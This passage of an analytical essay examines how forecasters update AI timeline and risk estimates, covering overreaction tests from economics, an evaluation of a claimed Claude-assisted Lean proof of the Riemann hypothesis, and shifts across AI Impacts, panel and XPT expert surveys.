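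The test is more informative with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half. Random noise in people's answers also adds movement, but the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

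Forecasters can move too much by exaggerating new evidence or by forgetting old evidence, like homeowners who discount floods from long ago. In one of the paper's simulations, giving slightly too little weight to earlier evidence produced 14% excess movement, and underweighting it somewhat more produced 66%.

A more serious problem with using this test on AI forecasts is that a late correction can look like an overreaction. When a forecast moves from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), so any increase from below 50% counts as excess movement. Suppose forecasters start much too low, at 10%, and climb to 20%, 30% and then 40% as they take in evidence they should have accepted earlier. Their movement is only 0.03, but their uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.24, so the test shows excess movement.

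### Errors and revisions

Economists use another test, which can separate the two when the outcome is available. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions of forecasts with the errors that remained afterwards, using a regression of this form:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best AI system will score 50% on a benchmark at the end of the year. After a demonstration they raise this to 70%, but the actual score is 64%. The revision was +20 points and the remaining error is −6. If this is typical, b is −6/20, or −0.3, and the forecaster should have made only 70% of each revision. A negative b therefore indicates overreaction, while a positive b means the forecaster should have moved further.

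In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran this regression on 22 series of professional forecasts of US economic variables such as growth, inflation and interest rates. For individual forecasters, b was negative in 14 of the 22 series, which means they tended to move too far. For the average forecast, b was positive in 17, which means it tended not to move far enough. For US GDP before adjusting for inflation, b was −0.22 for individuals and +0.56 for the average.

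Individual forecasters can overreact while their average underreacts, because they have different information. Each may overreact to what they have seen, but they don't react at all to what only their colleagues have seen, so the average lags behind what their combined information would support. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this lag appears even if every individual is rational, because some people haven't looked at the latest evidence yet and others rightly discount it because their view of it is noisy. The median of an AI survey could therefore respond too little to a demonstration even if most of the experts who noticed it overreacted.

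Striking events can reduce the lag. In a 2010 version of their paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated that average inflation forecasts normally gave new information less than half the weight it deserved. They found no important lag in economic forecasts made shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, probably because everyone noticed the event and revised at once. The salience of an AI demonstration might likewise improve the average forecast by making experts look at evidence that many of them had missed.

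Nobody can calculate the error in an AGI forecast yet, but in 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that doesn't need outcomes. It compares each revision of a forecast with the one before. If increases tend to follow increases, forecasters were moving too little each time, and if decreases tend to follow increases, they were moving too far. In *Information Rigidities*, Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) applied Nordhaus's test to forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. Average forecasts were substantially more sluggish than individual ones, which fits the results from the error test.

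### Weak and strong evidence

Whether people overreact may depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler told 500 participants that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card, and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. If 60% of the cards in one deck and 40% in the other were diamonds, seeing a diamond should have raised their estimate for the first deck from 50% to 60%.

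The researchers varied the decks to test 16 strengths of evidence. Participants overreacted when the card should have moved their estimate to less than 60% and underreacted when it should have moved it to more than about 67%. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64%, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Participants treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

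Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to these answers, in which perceived strength is 0.88 × S^0.76 and S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Applied to a forecaster who starts at 20%, it gives these results:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio the forecaster acts on | Correct new forecast | Forecaster's new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 33% | 33% |
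| 6 | 3.9 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 83% | 66% |

The error from one weak piece of evidence is too small to see in the table, but it can accumulate. Ten independent news items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should take the forecaster from 20% to 39%. If they overestimate the strength of each one in the same way, they end up at 52%. So a steady flow of minor releases could distort AI forecasts more than a historic breakthrough, which people may well underrate.

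This is an extrapolation from card draws, where participants could tell from the decks how strong the evidence was. Someone watching an AI demonstration has to guess how strong the evidence is, and a polished presentation may make weak evidence look strong. Participants who saw three cards at once also gave too little weight to the number of cards, which would partly offset the accumulation if forecasters get their news in batches. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions, so experts might too.

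Markets show a similar pattern with much more money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues studied 4 million daily prices of S&P 500 options and bets on more than 20,000 sporting events. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the day's news carried little information about it, and too little when the outcome was close. Most AGI forecasts concern outcomes years away, so this evidence suggests they are more prone to overreaction than forecasts of next month's benchmark scores.

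### What each test needs

| Test | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Forecasts before and after, and a separate estimate of the likelihood ratio | People can choose a ratio that justifies the jump |
| Movement against uncertainty (Augenblick and Rabin) | Repeated probabilities for many fixed events | Noise, or a shared underestimate, looks like overreaction |
| Errors against revisions (Coibion and Gorodnichenko) | Repeated forecasts by the same people, and the outcomes | Noise looks like overreaction, and averaging looks like underreaction |
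| Revisions against earlier revisions (Dovern and colleagues) | At least three forecasts of the same event by the same people | Noise looks like overreaction, and averaging looks like underreaction |

Noise is a problem for the error test because a slip in entering a forecast affects both the revision and the remaining error. If someone means 40% but enters 45%, their revision is five points too high and their remaining error is five points too low, which makes b more negative. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions for one date with errors for another, and still found overreaction. Permanent differences between people can have the opposite effect when researchers pool their answers. Optimists keep getting bad news, so they revise downwards and still end up too high, which looks like underreaction even if they respond to the news correctly.

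The movement test requires probabilities because dates, unlike probabilities, have no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, there could be a rational forecaster who was almost certain to report it, since a tiny chance of an extremely distant date can balance any number of moves in the other direction. To test date forecasts, researchers would also have to ask forecasters how uncertain they were.

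Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about fourteen paths like the one from 20% to 60% to 35%. Even fourteen may be too few, because when they simulated forecasters who gave evidence 20% too much weight, the test detected the error only 10% of the time with ten questions and 62% with a hundred.

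A thousand experts answering one question about AGI don't provide a thousand independent tests of overreaction, because they react to the same news and the question has only one outcome. Researchers can get more independent tests by asking about many separate benchmarks and milestones that resolve within a year or two. But news is more informative about these short-term questions, so experts who update well on them may still overreact when they forecast AGI.

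Forecasters may also report something other than what they believe. Bordalo and colleagues discuss two incentives that could distort the error test. People competing to be the most accurate may exaggerate their private information to stand out, while those protecting a reputation may revise in small steps to avoid looking inconsistent. An AI expert publicly committed to a long timeline could change their mind on the day of a demonstration but take two years to admit it, and their published forecasts would look like slow learning.

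## How much a given demonstration shows

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision once a forecaster has a likelihood ratio, but the forecaster has to supply the ratio, and it's easy to pick one that justifies a jump already made. It is safer to weigh the feat first and look at anyone's forecast afterwards. Seven questions cover most of what matters:

1. Did anyone name the task in advance, or did the developer choose it after succeeding?
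2. How many attempts and failures went unreported?
3. What did people contribute?
4. What did it cost?
5. Can outsiders check the result?
6. Does the skill carry over to tasks without a checkable answer?
7. Did existing trends already predict it?

A good test case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with the company's AI model, Claude, and released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), with an error never much larger than √n.

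### A target named in advance

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone and who treats the proof as strong evidence. His first reason is that for three decades people had named this result, more than any other in mathematics, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. After earlier successes, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

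Suppose a weak AI system has a 2% chance of solving any one of 100 famous problems, and a strong system has a 10% chance. If a developer tries all 100 and announces any successes, the weak system has an 87% chance of solving at least one, and the strong system is almost certain to. The news that "AI has solved a famous problem" is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely if the system is strong as if it is weak. If everyone had agreed beforehand to watch one problem, a solution to it would be five times as likely from the strong system.

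There were some advance warnings. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Häggström also remembered the blogger Scott Alexander using the same example in 2019, but found on checking that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead. People can easily remember a prediction as closer to the outcome than it was. That matters little here, because very few problems had this status. In the example above, watching two problems instead of one lowers the ratio only from 5 to 4.8.

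Unreported failures distort the evidence in a similar way. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, but a count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of problems tried. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

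Alpöge published a timeline of advances from October 6 to November 16, with no count of dead ends. Hidden failures matter less for this proof than for most feats, because a proof is valid however many attempts it took, and nobody could switch to a different target halfway through. Those failures would matter a lot to someone judging how reliably AI could do such work again.

### Human help and cost

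Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested a crucial step, the length of a chain of constructions in the argument. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics used in the later steps.

Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* says this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge perhaps the best person at getting new theorems out of AI. He can't tell how much of that comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but suspects "some of both".

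Separating Alpöge's contribution from the model's would require comparisons that nobody has published, such as giving the same model to other number theorists or giving Alpöge an older model. Until then, the proof is good evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but weaker evidence of what the AI can do alone. Most forecasters' definitions of AGI require an AI that can work alone.

Reports of a demonstration should mention even small amounts of human help. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. The agent needed help once because it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The paper recommends that researchers document every human intervention, release the logs and report the cost.

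A demonstration's cost matters because one that takes an enormous amount of computing shows what the richest laboratories can do now, which may be some way beyond what anyone else can afford. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge used an internal model, so outsiders can't estimate the cost from public prices.

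### What the computer check settles

Alpöge did not release a readable paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds, each of which rules out a different kind of mistake:

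- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, so the code doesn't prove something that merely resembles it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end is exactly the vetted statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, which makes it very unlikely to depend on a bug in Lean.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also searched all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

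Doubts about correctness should therefore not lower the likelihood ratio, but it is still unclear how the proof works. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. The proof will be better evidence of original thinking if it rests on a surprising new idea than if it is a huge combination of known techniques.

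A check on the code also doesn't cover any English version that comes with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper showing that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof released alongside it.

### Does the skill carry over?

A checker makes the result trustworthy, but may also explain why AI could achieve it. The checker lets a system test each step, discard what fails and try again, an advantage the system lacks on most other work.

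Yudkowsky thinks the advantage extends far enough to be dangerous. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and he thinks that includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is too weak for a weapon, but the same production line might soon make weapons-grade uranium. Häggström agrees, arguing that mathematical ability has a lot in common with skill at AI research.

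In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published ten days before the proof, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made what is now the main reply. They accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and expect fast progress to continue. But they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones, and think AI research involves a lot of open-ended work.

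Their evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing power to produce a paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

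Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent, so lack of money wasn't the problem. They also received dozens of automated reviews, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours.

Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and developers have released stronger models since. The experiment also covers only one point in time, so it is evidence of a wide gap but not that the gap is growing.

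The disagreement is about AI research. Some research tasks can be scored automatically, and Kirgis and colleagues list several cases where agents have beaten human experts at them, including speeding up the training of small language models. Nobody has an automatic score for choosing a hypothesis or recognising that an approach has failed. Alpöge supplied at least some of that judgment in the Riemann proof when he chose the line of attack, which supports Kapoor and colleagues. However, Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so AI can sometimes find its own approach, at least in mathematics.

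### Feeling faster and being faster

People who use AI every day can badly misjudge whether it helps with ordinary work. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or barred AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

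The trial tested the tools of early 2025 on people who knew their code extremely well, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks even these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part. For example, if AI makes half of programmers twice as fast and the rest 1.1 times as fast, a study that attracts only the second group will find that AI makes programmers 1.1 times as fast.

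In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that AI sped up their work fourfold. This sample is probably biased in the other direction, since people who work at an AI company are more likely than most to be enthusiastic about its product and good at using it. They also reported their impressions, which the METR trial found to be unreliable. Someone who uses AI to build a tool in an hour instead of a day may report an eightfold gain, even if they would never have bothered to build it without AI.

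The rise in the survey average is harder to dismiss than its level. Seven months earlier, the average was 1.25. If the staff always reported twice the true figure, the true figure would still have risen from about 0.6, a slowdown, to 2. Exaggeration could explain the whole rise only if the staff had come to exaggerate much more over those months, which is possible if an exciting new model arrived during that time.

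The programmers in the 2025 trial reported a gain when there was none, so their reports would have been much the same whether or not AI was helping. A forecaster should therefore give testimonials a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### What the trend already implied

By November 2026 there were strong signs that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be close. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the "nontrivial zeros" of a certain function all lie on a single line. In October OpenAI released an AI proof that none of them is more than 3/8 away from that line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the argument, and Aaronson thinks it already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. A month before that release, according to Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page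 proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026), Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. AI had therefore recently shown that it could do deep number theory and write Lean on this scale.

Most people had not connected the two. Häggström notes that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just days before the announcement, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Aaronson came closer when someone asked him at dinner the night before whether a proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

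A forecaster's surprise at a feat is a poor measure of how much new evidence the feat provides. Forecasters who had revised their views substantially in October needed to revise them less in November than those who had ignored October's results and had two months of evidence to take in at once. But even someone who had followed every result learned something from the proof, because the earlier successes had not ruled out that AI would stall on the hardest problems.

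### A discovery with a disputed human share

Suppose an AI company announces that its agents have searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists use to edit genes. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. A university biologist then says that her team had already found much the same thing, and that she suspects people at the company told the agents where to look. The company denies it.

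This hypothetical feat would be much weaker evidence than the Riemann proof, because nobody had named the enzyme in advance as a test of AI and outsiders can't run a program to confirm that it is an important discovery.

The dispute about human help also matters more here. Deciding which of many DNA sequences to study is open-ended work, so if the agents did that alone, the finding would be evidence against the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe. If people told the agents roughly where to look, the finding would mostly show that AI can search databases quickly, which few people doubt.

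*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute over credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which its agents reached in 88 hours after years of human research on the problem. In this case, at least, the theorem is true regardless of who deserves the credit.

### Discounting what AI has already done

All seven questions give sceptics reasons to discount a feat, and people can misuse them. Observers of AI have long complained that once a machine can do something, people decide it never required much intelligence. In September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Two years later, when Aaronson told his nine-year-old son about the proof, the boy said he wasn't surprised.

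Häggström discusses how people often discount an AI result by suggesting that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. This is partly right, because an early solution is evidence that the AI was better than people thought, that the problem was easier, or both. But Nate Soares, who also writes about AI risk, replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding far more efficient ways to build AI might be too. People who repeatedly discount results this way are admitting that they overestimate how hard problems are for AI, so they should lower their estimates for the problems that remain.

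Small discounts can add up to a large error, even when no single one looks unreasonable. Suppose a forecaster at 20% sees five independent feats, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together, the feats should raise the forecast to about 65%, but it stays at 20% if the forecaster finds a reason to treat each ratio as 1.

When someone discounts a demonstration, one test is whether they would have done so before it happened. Someone who said in October that an expert-guided, computer-checked proof would mean little for AGI can consistently say so now, but anyone who thought AI couldn't produce such a proof has to revise that view.

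### Ratios for two feats

Suppose a forecaster, just before the Riemann proof, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 10% chance that such an AGI would cause a catastrophe. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Feat | Ratio for "AGI by 2030" | New forecast | Ratio for "catastrophe if AGI arrives" | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | 3 | 43% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Enzyme finding (hypothetical) | 1.1 | 22% | 1.1 | 11% |

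The ratio of 3 comes from assuming that the proof had a 15% chance of appearing by now if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Both chances are low because even most people who had followed the October results expected the proof to take longer.

Yudkowsky disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about the second number, the 5% chance of seeing the proof if AGI is not close. If success at this level is rare unless AGI is close, the 5% might be 2.5%, which makes the ratio 6 and the new forecast 60%. If AI can advance quickly in mathematics while progressing slowly on open-ended work, the proof was almost as likely without AGI being close. Raising the 5% to 12% lowers the ratio to 1.25 and the forecast to 24%.

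The ratios for catastrophe are close to 1 because neither feat shows much about whether people could control a more powerful system. Both are slightly above 1, the proof because faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, and the enzyme finding because skill in biology could help someone cause harm. A forecaster who thinks safety depends mostly on having enough time might give the proof a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the 10% to 14%.

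The forecaster's overall risk of a catastrophe from AGI built by 2030 still more than doubles after the proof, from 2% to 4.7%, but nearly all of that increase comes from the higher probability of AGI by 2030. With that probability at 43%, an overall estimate of 15% would mean treating a proof about prime numbers as evidence that AI is dangerous, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 5.

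## How surveyed experts' timelines and risk estimates have moved

Asking experts the same questions before and after AI advances is the most direct way to learn how they react to them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and kept nearly all of its questions the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about four months after the 2022 survey closed and ten months before the 2023 survey opened.

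### Thirteen years closer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three surveys. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

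| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | May–June | June–August | October |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | Above 15% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that HLMI turns out "extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that HLMI turns out "extremely bad", mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

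The median HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen between 2022 and 2023. The later shift reflects a substantial change in the underlying probabilities, although a median can jump a long way without one. The date for a 10% chance also came forward, from 2029 to 2027. Counting from each survey, the wait for a 10% chance fell from about seven years to four and the wait for a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24, so both shrank by more than a third. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference in the median this large would arise by chance in about one in 10,000 samples.

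The forecast date for full automation of labor moved even further, becoming 48 years earlier, but it is harder to trust. Machines reach this milestone when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not companies deploy them. This is almost the same as HLMI, yet respondents put it about 70 years later, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation also moved 28 years later, while AI was improving and the HLMI date stayed about the same. Because answers can drift that far for no apparent reason, the 48-year move is weak evidence of what researchers learned from ChatGPT.

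Forecasts for specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys had 32 tasks in common, including folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. These forecasts had less room to move earlier, because most were within about ten years and AI could arguably do some of the tasks already. Even so, one year out of ten is a proportionally smaller change than thirteen out of 37.

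Researchers changed their minds most about the broadest and most distant question. General excitement would produce this pattern, but so would a reasonable response to a chatbot that could do a wide range of tasks, because that range was more surprising than its skill at any one of them.

Excitement would probably have changed respondents' other answers too, but those mostly stayed the same. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that vastly superhuman AI would exist by then. The share who thought progress in their own area had sped up during their career rose only from 56% to 60%, which was still below the 67% recorded in 2016.

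The 2023 respondents also estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from those estimates puts human-level performance 19 years away, whereas they forecast HLMI in 24 years. Their HLMI forecast was therefore no earlier than their view of past progress implied, though excitement could have influenced both answers.

### Estimates of danger did not rise with them

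While the dates came closer, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% by 2023, so these measures don't show a rise that the median missed.

The fall in the mean could partly reflect who answered. In 2022, 559 of the 738 people who started the survey answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023, when AI Impacts offered respondents $50. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. If people who had thought less about it were more likely to drop out in 2022, that year's mean was too high.

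Sampling luck is a less likely explanation for the five-point fall in the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed 1,321 researchers' answers to a similar question from 2023 and found a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much spread, the average of 559 answers would usually be within two points of the true average.

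However, these questions would have largely missed any increase in risk from HLMI arriving sooner. The "extremely bad" question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so it measured only how dangerous they thought it would be. Two other questions asked for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment without assuming HLMI, but they set no deadline, so an earlier arrival would hardly have changed the answers. Their medians were 5% and 10% in both AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A version with a 100-year deadline appeared only in 2023.

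An estimate of the risk by a nearer deadline should have gone up. If we interpolate between the published dates, the 2022 forecast implies roughly a one-in-three chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 2023 forecast gives one half. If the risk once HLMI is built stays at 5%, the risk from HLMI built by 2047 rises from about 1.7% to 2.5%. Someone who knew only that timelines had shortened by thirteen years might have expected a much bigger increase.

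AI researchers therefore seem to have treated the year's news as evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but not of how dangerous it is. Their support for safety research also grew little after ChatGPT's release. The share who thought society should prioritise it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then to 70% after the release.

Researchers may have become more alarmed since then. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.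 In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

The two surveys asked different questions, though, and a researcher can come to favor a slowdown without changing any of their probability estimates. Public warnings are even weaker evidence about experts in general, because experts who have become more worried are more likely to make news than those who haven't.

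### Who answers

AI Impacts invited a new set of authors for each survey, so the averages could have moved because the respondents changed. Experts disagree enough for this to matter. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. In such a survey, replacing a tenth of the experts, all of whom answered 30%, with people who answered 81% would raise the average by five points without anyone changing their mind.

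The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues, while the 2022 survey invited authors from only two. This probably doesn't explain the shift, because the 58% of respondents who came from the original two venues gave answers very similar to those of the whole group.

Critics worry more about people who refuse to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace (2025) replies in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median risk estimate of 5%.

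Refusals like Dietterich's affect the estimates in any one survey more than the change between surveys. If the same kinds of people refuse every time, they distort each survey equally, and the difference between surveys is still informative. Refusals would distort that difference only if the kinds of people refusing changed, for instance because sceptics saw headlines about the 2022 results and stayed away in 2023. That would have raised the average risk estimate, but the average fell.

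### Asking the same people again

A panel removes the problem by comparing each person's forecasts with their own earlier ones. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran what they believe was the first panel on AI timelines. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to complete earlier forecasts. Between the two surveys, the date by which those 49 researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

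Zhang and colleagues did not find the 14-year difference statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be chance. They also surveyed a new group of 2018 conference authors, whose date for a slightly easier target was 2060. The date for everyone in the 2016 survey was 2058. (AI Impacts combines the same 2016 answers differently and gets 2061, so the choice of method alone can move the date by three years.) Comparing only the two full groups suggests that opinion did not change, while the panel suggests that some individuals may have become more sceptical.

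The same researchers moved their forecasts for many specific milestones earlier. Across the full groups, forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, by 25 years for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller and by 29 years for doing well in the Putnam mathematics competition. This happened even though the 2019 survey set a higher bar, asking when someone would publicly achieve each milestone and not just when it would be feasible. Grace and colleagues, who averaged the answers differently, found that 15 of 18 milestones were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, so the size of these shifts is uncertain.

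Still, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a researcher's milestone dates and their HLMI date. Someone who expected machines to write bestsellers soon was not reliably more likely to expect HLMI soon. This casts doubt on whether experts build their long-range forecasts from concrete evidence. If milestone and HLMI forecasts are only loosely connected, a striking demonstration could shift an expert's HLMI date through the general impression it makes, and strong results on individual tasks could fail to shift it at all.

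### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) accidentally came close to being a before-and-after experiment on ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, forecasters made their last changes on October 31, and a follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT came out during the follow-up.

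One question appeared in both. It asked for the chance that, in some year before 2100, the world economy would be more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. Growth that fast has never happened, and many people think only very advanced AI could cause it. Hadshar gives these medians, with the number of people who answered:

| Group | Tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
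| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

Superforecasters' forecasts hardly changed between the tournament and the follow-up survey, while experts' fell sharply, even as ChatGPT was impressing the public. This drop may not mean that experts changed their minds, because the two columns don't cover the same people. The tournament column includes only people who also took the follow-up survey, but most people in the follow-up column had not answered the question in the tournament. Among AI experts, 18 of the 23 were new to it, so the median could have dropped to 5% even if the other five had kept their original answers, as long as most of the newcomers gave low ones.

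The conditions changed too. In the tournament, people worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for accuracy, while in the follow-up they answered alone with no reward. Some probably answered the follow-up in November, before ChatGPT was released, and the published medians don't separate them from the rest. The follow-up also asked about the same growth by 2070 in different words, and AI experts gave a median of 15%, three times their answer for the longer period to 2100. With answers this inconsistent, a moderate reaction to ChatGPT could go undetected.

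Comparing the AGI forecasts would be even more misleading, because the two questions used different criteria. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In the follow-up, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but that question required AI cheap enough to fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. This is probably a much higher bar, so the lower figure does not show that they had become more sceptical.

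The tournament is therefore weak evidence against a large surge in superforecasters' expectations in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, and it provides almost no evidence about AI experts.

### Nine months of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

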